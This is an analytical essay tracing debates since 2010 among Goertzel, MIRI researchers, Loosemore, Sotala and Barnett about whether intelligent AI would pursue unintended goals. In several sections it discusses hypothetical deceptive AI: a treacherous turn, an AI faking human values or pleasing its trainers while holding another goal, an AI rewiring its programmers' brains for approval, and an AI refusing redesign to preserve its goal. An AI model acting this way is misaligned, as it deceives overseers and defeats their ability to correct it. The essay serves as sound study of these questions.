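Armstrong predicted that the range of realistic goals would shrink once people learned how to build AI. Ben Goertzel was already trying to build one, and he thought the range had never been wide. He ran the company Novamente and led OpenCog, an open-source project to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as many kinds of problems as a person can. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and made Goertzel its Director of Research. By 2010 the institute had stopped supporting the project, but Goertzel was still one of the institute's advisers.

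### The "Scary Idea"

In October 2010 Goertzel wrote a blog post called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which also appeared on the website of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Supporters of the Singularity Institute had filled the comments under an earlier post with warnings that OpenCog would kill everyone if it worked. The belief behind these warnings, which he called the Scary Idea, was that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four premises:

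- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon turn into one with little or no respect for them.
- Once an AI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely. It improves itself over and over, becomes vastly more intelligent, and leaves people little hope of stopping it.
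- A hard takeoff will very probably produce an AI that doesn't respect humans' right to exist, unless it starts from a provably friendly design.

Goertzel thought the argument made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible", though he wondered whether broad intelligence might bring some sense of connection with other beings. He agreed much less with the other premises. He doubted that human values are fragile, because they have changed many times and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but very unlikely before some system had plainly shown the general intelligence of a very clever human. He expected progress up to that point to be fairly gradual. He had no strong sense of what would result from a takeoff that began with an apparently friendly AI, which he thought would depend on features of the system that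 people could discover only by experimenting with simpler ones.

Goertzel more or less accepted the premise closest to the orthogonality thesis but disputed the steps that lead from it to a prediction. He wrote that showing that something scary is possible is very different from having an argument that it is likely.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a program holds in the real world only under assumptions about physics, and nobody knows how to turn "friendly" into a precise mathematical goal. But this is no argument against the Scary Idea, because if AGI without a proof is deadly and a proof is impossible, the natural conclusion is that nobody should build AGI.

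Goertzel proposed instead that people build early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and study their ethics along with their abilities. They could then decide what to do next, including whether to pause. The plan makes sense only if early systems are too weak to do great harm, so it depends heavily on his view that a takeoff would not be sudden.

### The exchange with Muehlhauser

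Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, debated Goertzel in writing from January to May 2012. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), they argued about a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse.

Goertzel's working definition of intelligence was "achieving complex goals in complex environments", which doesn't limit what the goals are about. He still felt that the Mickey Mouse goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser asked what "stupid" meant here, since it wasn't the opposite of "intelligent" under either man's definition. If Goertzel meant the goal was stupid by the standard of his own goals, of course it was, but that doesn't show what another agent would do.

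By March Goertzel had a better answer. He thought that if people built a highly intelligent system, let it interact freely with the world, and allowed it to revise its top-level goals in the light of experience, it would be very unlikely to end up with a goal involving Mickey Mouse. He also suspected that no real system could be strictly devoted to an explicit goal, because pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computing. An efficient mind would therefore do much of its work through processes that those goals don't fully control, and these processes could gradually change its goals. Goertzel admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but added that the Singularity Institute, which paid people to think about these things full-time, had none for the claim that such a machine is possible. Armstrong's paper, published the following year, tried to supply that argument.

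Muehlhauser opened the second half of the debate by recommending Bostrom's new paper. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Goertzel replied that the orthogonality thesis may be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He countered with an interdependency thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent." He meant that, in the actual world, different levels of intelligence are highly correlated with different probability distributions over final goals.

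The orthogonality and interdependency theses could both be true. Most people who can play a violin concerto love music, but someone could learn to play one purely for money. Likewise, a strong correlation between intelligence and certain goals doesn't rule out other combinations. The interdependency thesis also leaves open which goals go with high intelligence. Bostrom remarked that a superintelligence devoted to the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. This also describes a correlation, but a worrying one, because it favors goals other than human values.

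Goertzel guessed that calculating pi is too simple to need a superintelligence, and that this goal would probably be "subverted" once a system that had it was connected to the real world. A reader of the dialogue objected that people spend whole careers on pi, designing algorithms and even building supercomputers to calculate it. This shows that a clever mind can stay interested in pi, but these people also have other goals, so they aren't examples of a mind whose only final goal is to calculate it.

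Muehlhauser replied to Goertzel in three ways.

To avoid the word "intelligence", he suggested talking about "optimization power", an agent's ability to shape the world according to its preferences, across a very broad range of preferences and environments. On this definition, a machine with the final goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would be very good at proving it, by whatever means necessary. This answers the complaint that some goals are too stupid for an intelligent machine, at least where "stupid" only expresses distaste. It does not answer the interdependency thesis, because one can still ask which goals real systems with great optimization power will have. Goertzel also doubted that "optimizing" would be a useful description of a superhuman mind. He compared it to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power", which is partly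 accurate but misses most of what people do.

Muehlhauser asked why a system would decide that its final goal is stupid and change it, when it has an instrumental reason to keep the goal. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a paperclip maximizer to realize that its goal is foolish and give it up. But it assumes that the system already has the goal and that the goal governs how the system changes itself. Goertzel had questioned both assumptions. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which Muehlhauser wrote with Louie Helm, makes the second assumption explicit in a footnote. The footnote says the paper is about a future AI whose utility function assigns values to states of the world, and not the reinforcement learning agents of the time, which might tamper with their own reward instead.

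**Complex and fragile values.** Muehlhauser argued that a superhuman AGI would "almost certainly" optimize for something other than what humans want, because human values are complex and fragile and people are confused about them. Of the three replies, only this one addresses the practical question, and the case for expecting a bad outcome depends on it much more than on the orthogonality thesis.

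### How complex and how fragile?

Calling human values complex means that no short description captures them. People care about pleasure, but also about friendship, fairness, privacy, discovery and much else, and they make exceptions that they could not list in advance. Calling these values fragile means that an AI that gets only a small part of them wrong could still produce a future that people would hate.

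Some invented numbers can show how the two claims differ. Suppose that human values have 20 parts and that an AI's designers have a 95% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others. Their chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If values are so fragile that one missing part ruins everything, the designers will probably fail. Now suppose that the complexity of values and the designers' skill are the same, but values are robust enough that the future is still good with up to three parts missing. The designers' chance of success is then about 98%.

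Goertzel took the robust view, citing as evidence that human values have shifted throughout history without disaster. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the values always belonged to humans, who had much the same bodies, feelings and need for one another. Nobody has seen what happens when a far more powerful agent with a different makeup acts on values that are 95% right, so Muehlhauser had no such case to cite either.

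Complexity alone is mainly a reason not to expect anyone to write human values down as a formula. In the Scary Idea essay, Goertzel agreed that human values are complex, and added that they are fuzzy and always shifting. He concluded that an AI would have to learn them by interacting with people, because people grasp them more through habit, empathy and memory than through explicit rules. Children learn their native language this way, even though it is too complex for their parents to write down. But children's brains may be specially suited to learning both language and values, so this doesn't show that an AI would learn what its teachers intended.

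Muehlhauser ended the debate in May 2012 and let Goertzel have the last word. Goertzel used some of it to admit that his own position was no better supported. He felt strongly that OpenCog could grow into a benevolent mind if people raised it properly, but he could fully justify only the claim that this seemed plausible. He thought both sides relied on intuition but did not have to meet the same standard, because a rough hunch is often enough to start a project and hardly ever enough to get someone else's project banned. This is a fair description of politics, but it may not be a good rule for a project that might kill people who never agreed to it.

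### Rare minds and likely minds

Goertzel most often attacked the argument that a mind picked at random from mind-design space would almost certainly not be friendly. He reports in the first part of the dialogue that people at the Singularity Institute gave him this argument whenever he asked for their reasons. He always answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind.

A small model shows what is right about this answer. Let *d* stand for a possible design and *P*(*d* | process) for the probability that a given way of building AI ends up with that design. The chance that the process yields a friendly AI is

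*P*(friendly | process) = Σ *P*(*d* | process), summed over all friendly designs *d*.

The number of friendly designs doesn't by itself determine the chance of building a friendly AI, because the development process may heavily favour some designs over others. Suppose, using invented numbers, that only 100 of a million possible designs are friendly. A random draw would produce a friendly AI 0.01% of the time, but a team that teaches its AI carefully might produce one 80% of the time.

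An unfriendly AI can also be likely when most possible designs are friendly. Suppose 900,000 of the million designs are friendly, so a random draw would be safe 90% of the time. A company that keeps only the systems that make the most money might still end up with one of the 100,000 unfriendly designs 70% of the time. Its chance of a friendly AI would then be only 30%.

The random-mind argument is still useful for estimating how bad a failure would be, though not how often teaching fails. In the example of the careful team, teaching fails 20% of the time. If a failure were equally likely to produce any design, only about one failure in 10,000 would turn out friendly by luck. But failures probably aren't spread evenly across designs. A team that aims at human values and misses is likely to get something similar to them, and whether that is good enough depends again on how fragile those values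 are.

### "Made and taught"

Goertzel made his fullest case after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had brought the subject to a wide audience. *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* (Goertzel, 2015) reviewed the book together with a collection of Yudkowsky's blog posts. Goertzel still thought the words "in principle" ruined the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that thermodynamics allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, but nobody worries about that.

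The joke shows that something possible can be extremely unlikely, but it assumes that dangerous AI goals are unlikely too, which is what Goertzel needs to show. Physicists can explain why the chicken is so improbable because they know how many arrangements of molecules there are and how the molecules move. Nobody can do a similar calculation for the goals of future AI systems.

Goertzel's main argument was that the first AI systems will start as systems that people build, use, teach and talk to, and that their later development will depend on that start and on their experience. He concluded that it doesn't matter much whether Bostrom can conceive of a superintelligence with any goal he likes, or of a broad spectrum of minds that would all seek resources, since the minds people actually make may belong to a different spectrum. This succeeds as a criticism of the inference from "possible" to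 "likely", but it is incomplete as reassurance, because a process that isn't random can still reliably produce bad results, as factory farming does.

He also argued that a superintelligence would probably not keep the goals it began with. Children's interests change as they get better at achieving what they want, and he thought that an AI built to maximize its original goals forever could not develop in this way. In a contest between AI systems, he expected those that could create successors unlike themselves to have an advantage, because a system that can only create successors with the same utility function has fewer designs to choose from.

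This weakens the argument for goal preservation, but it also removes a source of reassurance for both Goertzel and Bostrom. If a superintelligence would outgrow a goal like making paperclips, it might also outgrow the kindness its teachers gave it. And if contests favour systems that create the most powerful successors, they give no advantage to successors that are good to people. Christiano's worry about systems that seek only to spread their own influence starts from much the same idea. Goertzel agreed that a self-improving AI would probably lose its initial goals, and partly agreed that its later goals would have little in common with human values, but he rejected the conclusion that this would probably kill us.

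### Did the institutes turn "possible" into "probable"?

Goertzel accused the other side of stating the Scary Idea with confidence and retreating to something milder when challenged. His best example, in the dialogue with Muehlhauser, is a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. As he remembers it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she brought up random minds. He answered that nobody wanted to build a random mind, and she said the risk was at least above zero and that with such high stakes people should be very careful. He says he had much the same argument with five other people from the institute over the years, including Yudkowsky.

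These are one man's recollections of arguments he thought he had won. But Muehlhauser said that he shared the frustration. He also stated publicly that the Scary Idea was a commonly held view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. Such a statement from the institute's own director supports much of the charge.

Goertzel's objection is fair to much of what the institute's people said in conversation, but much less fair to what they and their Oxford colleagues published. In a joint chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value, and Goertzel found this so hedged that it was almost obvious. Bostrom and Armstrong also limited what they claimed for the orthogonality thesis.

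In 2010 Goertzel had listed Bostrom among the thinkers who did not accept the Scary Idea, but in his later review he called Bostrom's book a more rigorous and sober presentation of it. He conceded that Bostrom never says outright that AGI from ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone, and based his reading on the book's tone and emphasis, above all in the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?". Goertzel summarized the chapter's answer as roughly "maybe", followed by ways doom could come about. One is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough. Another is "perverse instantiation", in which it achieves the goal it was given in a way nobody wanted. Goertzel complained that the book has no matching chapter on whether the default outcome is utopia.

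Much depends on whether "default" means the most likely outcome or what will happen if nobody does anything to prevent it. In the second sense, a house beside a river may flood by default yet stay dry for a century because its owners built a wall. Doom could likewise be the default outcome and still be unlikely, since almost everyone who builds AI will make some effort to avoid it. Goertzel read the chapter title in the first sense, which a clearer word could have ruled out.

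About ten years after Bostrom's paper, the Effective Altruism Forum post on "2.5 orthogonality theses" made a similar complaint. Goertzel had blamed Bostrom's way of writing, while the post blamed the thesis's name and some loose wording, and explicitly did not accuse Bostrom or Armstrong of trying to mislead anyone.

The post's author thought that people defend the modest claim about possibility and then argue as if they had shown that AI has a substantial chance of being unfriendly, or even that it almost certainly will be. The author cites as evidence the philosopher William MacAskill, who described the scenario most closely associated with *Superintelligence* as one in which the AI's aims would "almost certainly" differ from humanity's. The author also ran two small polls, with conflicting results. In one, 14 of 16 people said that the thesis implies no relationship between intelligence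 and goals, or only an extremely weak one. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is.

The replies show how easy the charge is to misapply. One reader quoted a passage in which Yudkowsky moves from orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid progress to the conclusion that unfriendly AI is a critical problem. The reader objected that this shows only that AI will not necessarily be friendly, not how hard it would be to make it friendly. Another reader pointed out that in the next sentence Yudkowsky says there are "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult, and the first reader admitted missing it. A third argued that orthogonality and instrumental convergence together do show that a random AI would probably be unfriendly, which is the argument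 Goertzel had been answering since 2010. But this reader agreed that the argument doesn't show how hard the problem is, and offered as separate evidence of its difficulty that many clever people had worked on it for years without finding a general solution they trusted.

The people who expected disaster based their argument about probability on the complexity and fragility of human values. The orthogonality thesis, which they sometimes cited instead, could not support their conclusion.

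### The value learning and value evolution theses

Late in 2015 Goertzel tried to describe what he expected instead of doom. Prompted by an article by the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, he wrote a post, which IEET also published, proposing two theses modelled on the form of Bostrom's.

Goertzel's **value learning thesis** is about an AI that grows from below human-level intelligence to human level under two conditions. First, people teach it some variety of human values with reasonable consistency and thoroughness, through its own dealings with people and not just in the abstract. Second, it has little computing power beyond the minimum it needs to do what its teachers ask. Goertzel claimed that such an AI, once it reaches human level, will very likely act on human values and judge people's actions by them.

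His reason is that having human values would be easier than faking them. A liar has to keep track of both the truth and the lies, and people who live for years in a foreign culture often sincerely adopt its ways. He used the complexity of human values as an argument for his own side, because more complex values should be harder to fake.

Faking human values probably would not take so much effort. An AI that works with people has to understand their values anyway to predict what they will do, so faking only adds the work of checking when it has to behave well. An AI might also sincerely learn a goal, such as pleasing its teachers, that agrees with human values throughout its education but diverges from them later. It would then neither hold human values nor be faking them. Goertzel allowed that the thesis might hold for some designs and not for others. He suggested that it would hold best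 for minds that understand others by reusing their own mental machinery, as he thought mirror neurons let humans do.

The condition about computing power also limits the thesis's scope, since a superintelligence would have plenty to spare. Goertzel's **value evolution thesis** covers what happens after an AI reaches human level. It starts with an AI that has human values and accepts "substrate independence", the idea that a mind's identity depends on its patterns and not on whether it runs on neurons or chips. The AI then improves itself conservatively, studying each change in advance and undoing the ones that turn out badly. According to the thesis, the minds it might become, and the probability of each, will closely resemble those that would result if a population of humans with the same values upgraded their own brains with the same care.

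Goertzel named two things that could make this false. Substrate independence might be wrong, in which case different hardware could lead humans and AI systems in different directions. Or small initial differences between the two groups might grow enormously over many rounds of change. In the second case, he argued, differences between individual humans would grow too, so both groups would end up scattered over a wide range of minds.

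Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't establish everything most people would want from a friendly AI. Goertzel expected the upgraded humans and the AI to end up with values radically different from ours. This didn't worry him, because people a thousand years from now would find our values obsolete anyway. But the thesis doesn't cover how these minds would treat humans who chose not to upgrade, and in 2010 he had wanted such people to be able to carry on as they were.

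A companion post, Goertzel (2015), *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs*, applies both theses to his own project. He suggested eight top-level goals for OpenCog, among them joy for sentient beings across the universe, the growth of new patterns, human fulfilment and the system's own survival. Its programmers would state most of them in ordinary language and tell the system not to obsess over the wording. He expected the system to end up with roughly human values, without inconsistencies such as caring much more about a starving child in front of it than about one on the other side of the world. He acknowledged that this value system closely matched his own.

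The post also describes how things could go wrong. A goal such as novelty may be too hard to calculate exactly, so the system would work with approximations. A bad approximation could lead it to conclude that it was achieving novelty when it wasn't, and even that it had nothing to gain from a better approximation. Goertzel noted that the same could happen with the goal of pleasing people, which is close to what Yudkowsky feared from a network trained on smiling faces. Goertzel's remedy was rich and varied contact with humans.

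He hoped that researchers would soon test the value learning thesis in the laboratory. They could teach the same values to several systems that differ only in spare computing power, then give each a chance to break the rules without penalty when it believes nobody is watching. If the thesis is right, the systems with little to spare will mostly behave as they were taught. If they cheat as soon as it is safe, or follow some substitute such as their teachers' approval, that would be evidence against the thesis. It is hard to make sure that a system believes nobody is watching, and one that suspects a test has a reason to behave well whatever it values.

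The value evolution thesis is much harder to test. Researchers could let several copies of a simple system modify themselves and see how far they drift apart, to learn something about how sensitive such systems are to small differences. But the thesis compares AI systems with humans who redesign their own brains, and no such humans exist.

In the journal article *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, Goertzel (2016) called his theses "far from definitively proven" but more solid and more relevant to the future of AGI than Bostrom's two. They are more relevant to the practical question than the orthogonality thesis, because they are about systems that people might build and teach. It is harder to see why they are more solid, since one example is enough to prove that a worthless goal is possible, whereas Goertzel has to show what usually happens when people teach an AI, and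 in 2016 nobody had an AI advanced enough to test that.

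## Would a machine that understands its makers still pursue a bad goal? The argument since 2012

Richard Loosemore, the AI researcher whose article prompted Goertzel's two theses about values, argued that the best-known stories about disastrous AI contradict themselves. He made this argument in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", a 2012 article for IEET, and at greater length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014).

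Loosemore's main example is a machine that is supposed to make people happy. The psychologist Gary Marcus had written in the *New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer with the goal of maximizing human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Loosemore answered that a machine this confused about pleasure would be confused about everything else. It might not realize that a million amps would fry its circuits, so it would never become powerful enough to hurt anyone. He argued that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would know that its makers didn't intend it to put people on a dopamine drip.

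The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker brought much the same objection to a far larger audience in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He mocked the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire human brains that still causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He considers working out what a speaker means to be part of intelligence. But he also says that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and MIRI's reply to Loosemore depends on that distinction.

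### The Golem Genie

Loosemore's main academic target was *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, the 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm. They imagine an unstoppable genie that gives you fifty years to supply a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature in Jewish folklore that does exactly as it is told. It is dangerous because it is powerful enough to find efficient methods that nobody expected, and so literal that it acts only on precise specifications, without common sense.

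Suppose you tell the genie to maximize pleasure, defined as neuroscientists define it, as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. The genie could restructure everyone's brain to add as much gloss as possible to one easily produced experience, such as lying still on the ground. Telling it to satisfy people's desires instead might not help, because one person's desires are often inconsistent and different people's desires conflict. The easiest solution might be to make everyone want only to lie on the ground.

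Muehlhauser and Helm see problems with giving a machine a rule against harming people. If the rule is separate from the machine's goals, they argue, the machine will treat it as an obstacle, and could delete it or build another machine without it. If the rule is one of its goals, someone has to define "harm" and "human", which is no easier than defining pleasure. They also distrust teaching by example, and repeat an old story about a neural network that the army trained to spot tanks in photographs, but which learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones instead. They conclude that an AI's goals must be explicit to be safe.

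Yet people are bad at stating what they want. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had not chosen. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they had preferred a face they had just rejected.

### Loosemore's contradiction

Loosemore says the description of the happiness machine is inconsistent, because the machine is so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet it believes that being kind to people might mean doing something to them violently against their will. He writes that we would question the sanity of a person who proposed this plan. He quotes a similar objection that Bill Hibbard made in 2006 to Yudkowsky's story about smiley faces, in which an AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a tiny smiley from a human face.

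Loosemore thinks people accept such stories because they imagine only one kind of AI, which stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements and calculates which action has the highest expected utility. He accuses them of assuming a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which nothing can make the AI doubt its reasoning once it has reached a conclusion. He argues that a very intelligent AI would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that its conclusions may depend on where it had to stop searching. If its programmers told it that the drip plan came from a design error, it would have every reason to believe them, so the story works only if the AI replies that it doesn't care.

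Loosemore prefers a design he calls swarm relaxation, in which a huge number of weak constraints act on one another until the system settles on an answer. He argues that a plan to drug everyone would conflict with thousands of pieces of such a system's knowledge about happiness, consent and what its makers wanted, and that no single goal statement could override them all. He says that the world's roughly seven billion humans are intelligences of this type, while nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical type. He also predicts that a logical AI would detect the conflict in its design and turn itself into a swarm system, so that the worst-designed AI would become safe. A later version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that it would become "(probably) safer".

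Humans are good evidence that a mind built on many weak constraints can work, but weaker evidence that it will be safe, since some humans do terrible things. Goal preservation is a bigger problem for the prediction about self-repair, because an AI that wants as much dopamine as possible would reject a redesign that made it give up the dopamine drip.

In a thread headed *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reader of the LessWrong version made the related point that the AI could be humble about all its beliefs and still have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken. Suppose its goal is to make people's brain chemistry match a sample taken from happy people. Its belief that the drip will achieve this may be true, in which case checking the belief would not reveal a mistake. Loosemore lists errors about facts, while the programmers' complaint is that the AI has the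 wrong goal. Loosemore replied that this argument merely repeated the idea his paper had attacked as incoherent.

### The genie that knows but doesn't care

In September 2013 Rob Bensinger, who joined MIRI around that time, answered Loosemore's 2012 article in an essay called "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In the essay, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that this disaster must be impossible, because the superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and nobody built it to hate him. He overlooks the possibility that it understands what he meant but doesn't have the goal of doing it.

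Two imaginary machines show the difference. They have exactly the same knowledge and, answering honestly, would give the same answers to a quiz about human happiness. Both predict that the drip would raise a chemical measure of happiness to 100 but horrify their makers. They also predict that better medicine, safer homes and more time with friends would raise it only to 60 but delight their makers. The machine that chooses plans by the chemical measure picks the drip, while the one that chooses by what its makers meant picks the other plan.

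Loosemore and Pinker are right that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. Its behavior depends on whether that knowledge is part of its goal system or only of its world model, the part that predicts what will happen. Loosemore's swarm design doesn't separate the two, so whatever the machine knows about happiness also affects what it does. Bensinger describes a machine that does separate them and uses its knowledge of the makers' intentions only to make predictions, such as whether someone is about to switch it off.

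Bensinger agreed that telling the machine to make people happy in the way we mean would work if anyone knew how to do it, but he thought the programmers would have to do it too early. They would write the goal into a "seed AI", a simple program that later improves itself. The seed would not yet understand the phrase "in the way we mean", so they would have to give it a rough substitute. The later superintelligence would see exactly where the substitute went wrong, but it would have no reason to correct the error, because the substitute would be its goal.

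Loosemore suggested separate checking code that would compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had already considered this in 2011, and warned that a machine with the goal of satisfying its programmers might do so most easily by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that was supposed to consult its programmers first would do this before consulting them. The answer depends on how the programmers write the check. Rewiring would work if the goal is to get as much approval as possible. But it would break the rules if the machine may carry out only plans that its programmers approved beforehand, while nobody was interfering with their minds. The programmers then have to define "approved" and "interfering" without leaving a loophole, and Loosemore doesn't say how.

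### Sotala's two theses

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, conceded more to Loosemore than Bensinger had. Sotala had argued MIRI's side, and at first he couldn't see the point of Loosemore's paper because he knew his side was not assuming a logical AI. Long discussions on Facebook persuaded him that Loosemore was right about something important.

Sotala imagines programmers training an AI on harder and harder tasks. They tell it to put a red block on a green one and turn off the lights. Then they ask it for a sonnet, and ask whether "a spring day" would do as well in the first line as "a summer's day". To get these right, the AI needs to know a great deal about what the programmers want. An AI that ignored context so completely that it took "make people happy" to mean the drip would have failed long before, perhaps by writing a sonnet when asked to stack the blocks.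 The programmers would therefore never have given it any power.

He concluded that Muehlhauser and Helm's paper was flawed because it had run together two claims:

- **The indifference thesis.** An AI doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. It is enough that it doesn't care about some of the things people care about.
- **The difficulty thesis.** It is so hard to make an AI care about human values in the right way that people may fail even if they take great care.

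Sotala thought the happiness examples support the indifference thesis but not the difficulty thesis. Most people would accept the indifference thesis anyway, Sotala thought, since humans pave over ants' nests without hating ants. On the difficulty thesis, Sotala argued that nobody can directly program a sentence like "maximize human happiness" into an AI, and that human values are like almost every other concept in being too complicated to capture in a short sentence.

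He had also noticed that algorithms trained on simple language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is valid, picked up much of the structure of the world. He gave up the strong difficulty thesis and defended a weaker one, that an AI will find it harder to learn and adopt human values than to learn most other concepts. One reason is that values have many "degrees of freedom". An AI's values might fit everything its teachers showed it, yet lead it to act unexpectedly in new situations. For example, it could learn from thousands of cases that happy people smile, have friends and say they are content, and which of these it valued might not matter until it could alter brains.

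A human example is an acquaintance of Sotala's who had almost no emotional empathy and believed until a rather late age that people cried deliberately, to get sympathy. This person was still socially successful, even charismatic. Someone can therefore behave correctly for years with a badly mistaken idea of other people's feelings. This weakens Goertzel's claim that human values are easier to have than to fake. It also limits what the tests with blocks and sonnets can show, since an AI might pass them all in order to serve some other goal.

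Sotala had expected even a careful effort to fail, but he came to think that some of the brightest people would probably solve the problem if they worked on it cautiously.

### Barnett's challenge

GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, could explain why a dopamine drip isn't what people mean by happiness, and it usually did what users intended even when they worded their requests badly. Some people concluded from this that MIRI had been wrong. MIRI's staff replied that they had never expected AI to have trouble understanding people.

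Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, thought this reply left something out. He agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, but he said MIRI had considered two other tasks hard. The first is to specify human values by producing a function that people can use to find out how good any outcome is. The second is to make an AI care about maximizing that function. Understanding alone doesn't accomplish the first task, because an AI that understands our values could lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 does answer questions about them, and Barnett thought its answers were nearly as good as an average person's. He concluded that a substantial part of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI expected and that MIRI should therefore be more optimistic, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

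In the comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said he had always been talking about getting values into an AI's preferences, not its predictions, and that prediction helps with this only as much as smooth ball bearings help someone build a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said he wasn't making the claim Yudkowsky was refuting.

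In another commenter's restatement of the disagreement, Yudkowsky argues that human values take a very long description, so an AI is unlikely to end up with exactly those values by luck. Barnett answers that the description is now very short, because a programmer can write "ask GPT what's good". Bensinger objected that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair, arguing that a stranger on the phone knows nothing about the decision and can't keep up with a superintelligence, whereas engineers could build a language model into the system so that the model and the rest of the system use the same knowledge.

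Bensinger's stronger argument builds on Yudkowsky's contrast between false beliefs and strange preferences. If a machine is wrong about brain chemistry, its drip won't work, so reality "bites back", but a machine that merely has the wrong goal gets no such correction. He concluded that preferences are harder to instil than beliefs.

A commenter called 1a3orn replied that developers decide what counts as a mistake in training, so they can penalize bad conduct as heavily as false statements. Bensinger answered that an AI might want only to calculate digits of pi and believe that it can best do so by pleasing its trainers. It would score as well as an AI that shared their goal. This shows that good behaviour in training doesn't prove that an AI has the intended goal, but it doesn't show how often training would produce such an AI.

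Nate Soares doubted that answering moral questions was the hard part of specifying values. He argued that a very powerful AI would search through far more possible futures than anyone has judged, and might find one that gets an excellent rating for the wrong reasons. If it looked for the future that GPT-4 would describe as happiest, it might find one that only sounds good when described. Barnett thought that judgment as good as an ordinary person's should be enough, and that MIRI's earlier essays had set no higher standard.

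### What the older texts say

The older texts support Yudkowsky on the narrow point. Bensinger's 2013 essay says outright that a superintelligence should understand our wishes better than we do. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes also distinguishes understanding a goal from pursuing it. Its example is that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. The agenda concludes that an AI has to be built to pursue the intended goal as well as to work out what that goal is.

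They also support Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specifying values as a hard problem in its own right. His main evidence is a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until the outcome you specified occurs. It doesn't understand English, so you show it her photograph and ask for her to be as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", because you would also have to cover burns, trauma, the family dog and countless other things.

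In May 2024 he added a note saying that people were misrepresenting the essay. He wrote that the pump isn't an AI and that the essay is about how long a complete description of human values would have to be. That length matters for what an AI must want, but not for what it can understand. This is a fair reading, because the pump doesn't understand anything. But the essay presents the description's length as an obstacle for anyone making a wish, and a model that can supply the missing details reduces the obstacle.

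Soares raised the same concern with specification in a 2017 talk, where he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes, and said the first difficulty was that the instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. Bensinger later explained that such examples were meant to show how hard it is to define even a small task so that a powerful optimizer can complete it without serious side effects. He said they were never about a machine that misunderstands the word "fill".

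The best evidence for Barnett is in Bensinger's 2013 essay. Bensinger said that the genie wouldn't care, but he also argued that programming an AI to understand "Be Friendly!" seemed at least as hard as programming friendliness into it directly. He thought the seed AI would be too simple to understand such instructions. Training on text has since produced models that understand them, before anyone has built a superintelligence.

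Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted language skills as good as GPT-4's so early, and that this changed some of their models of AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approved of another commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". One of Barnett's readers objected that the remark was about how soon one ability would follow the other, and it may still prove right about that. But someone who expects both abilities to arrive at nearly the same time has little reason to count on using a machine's understanding of English to make its control over the Earth safe.

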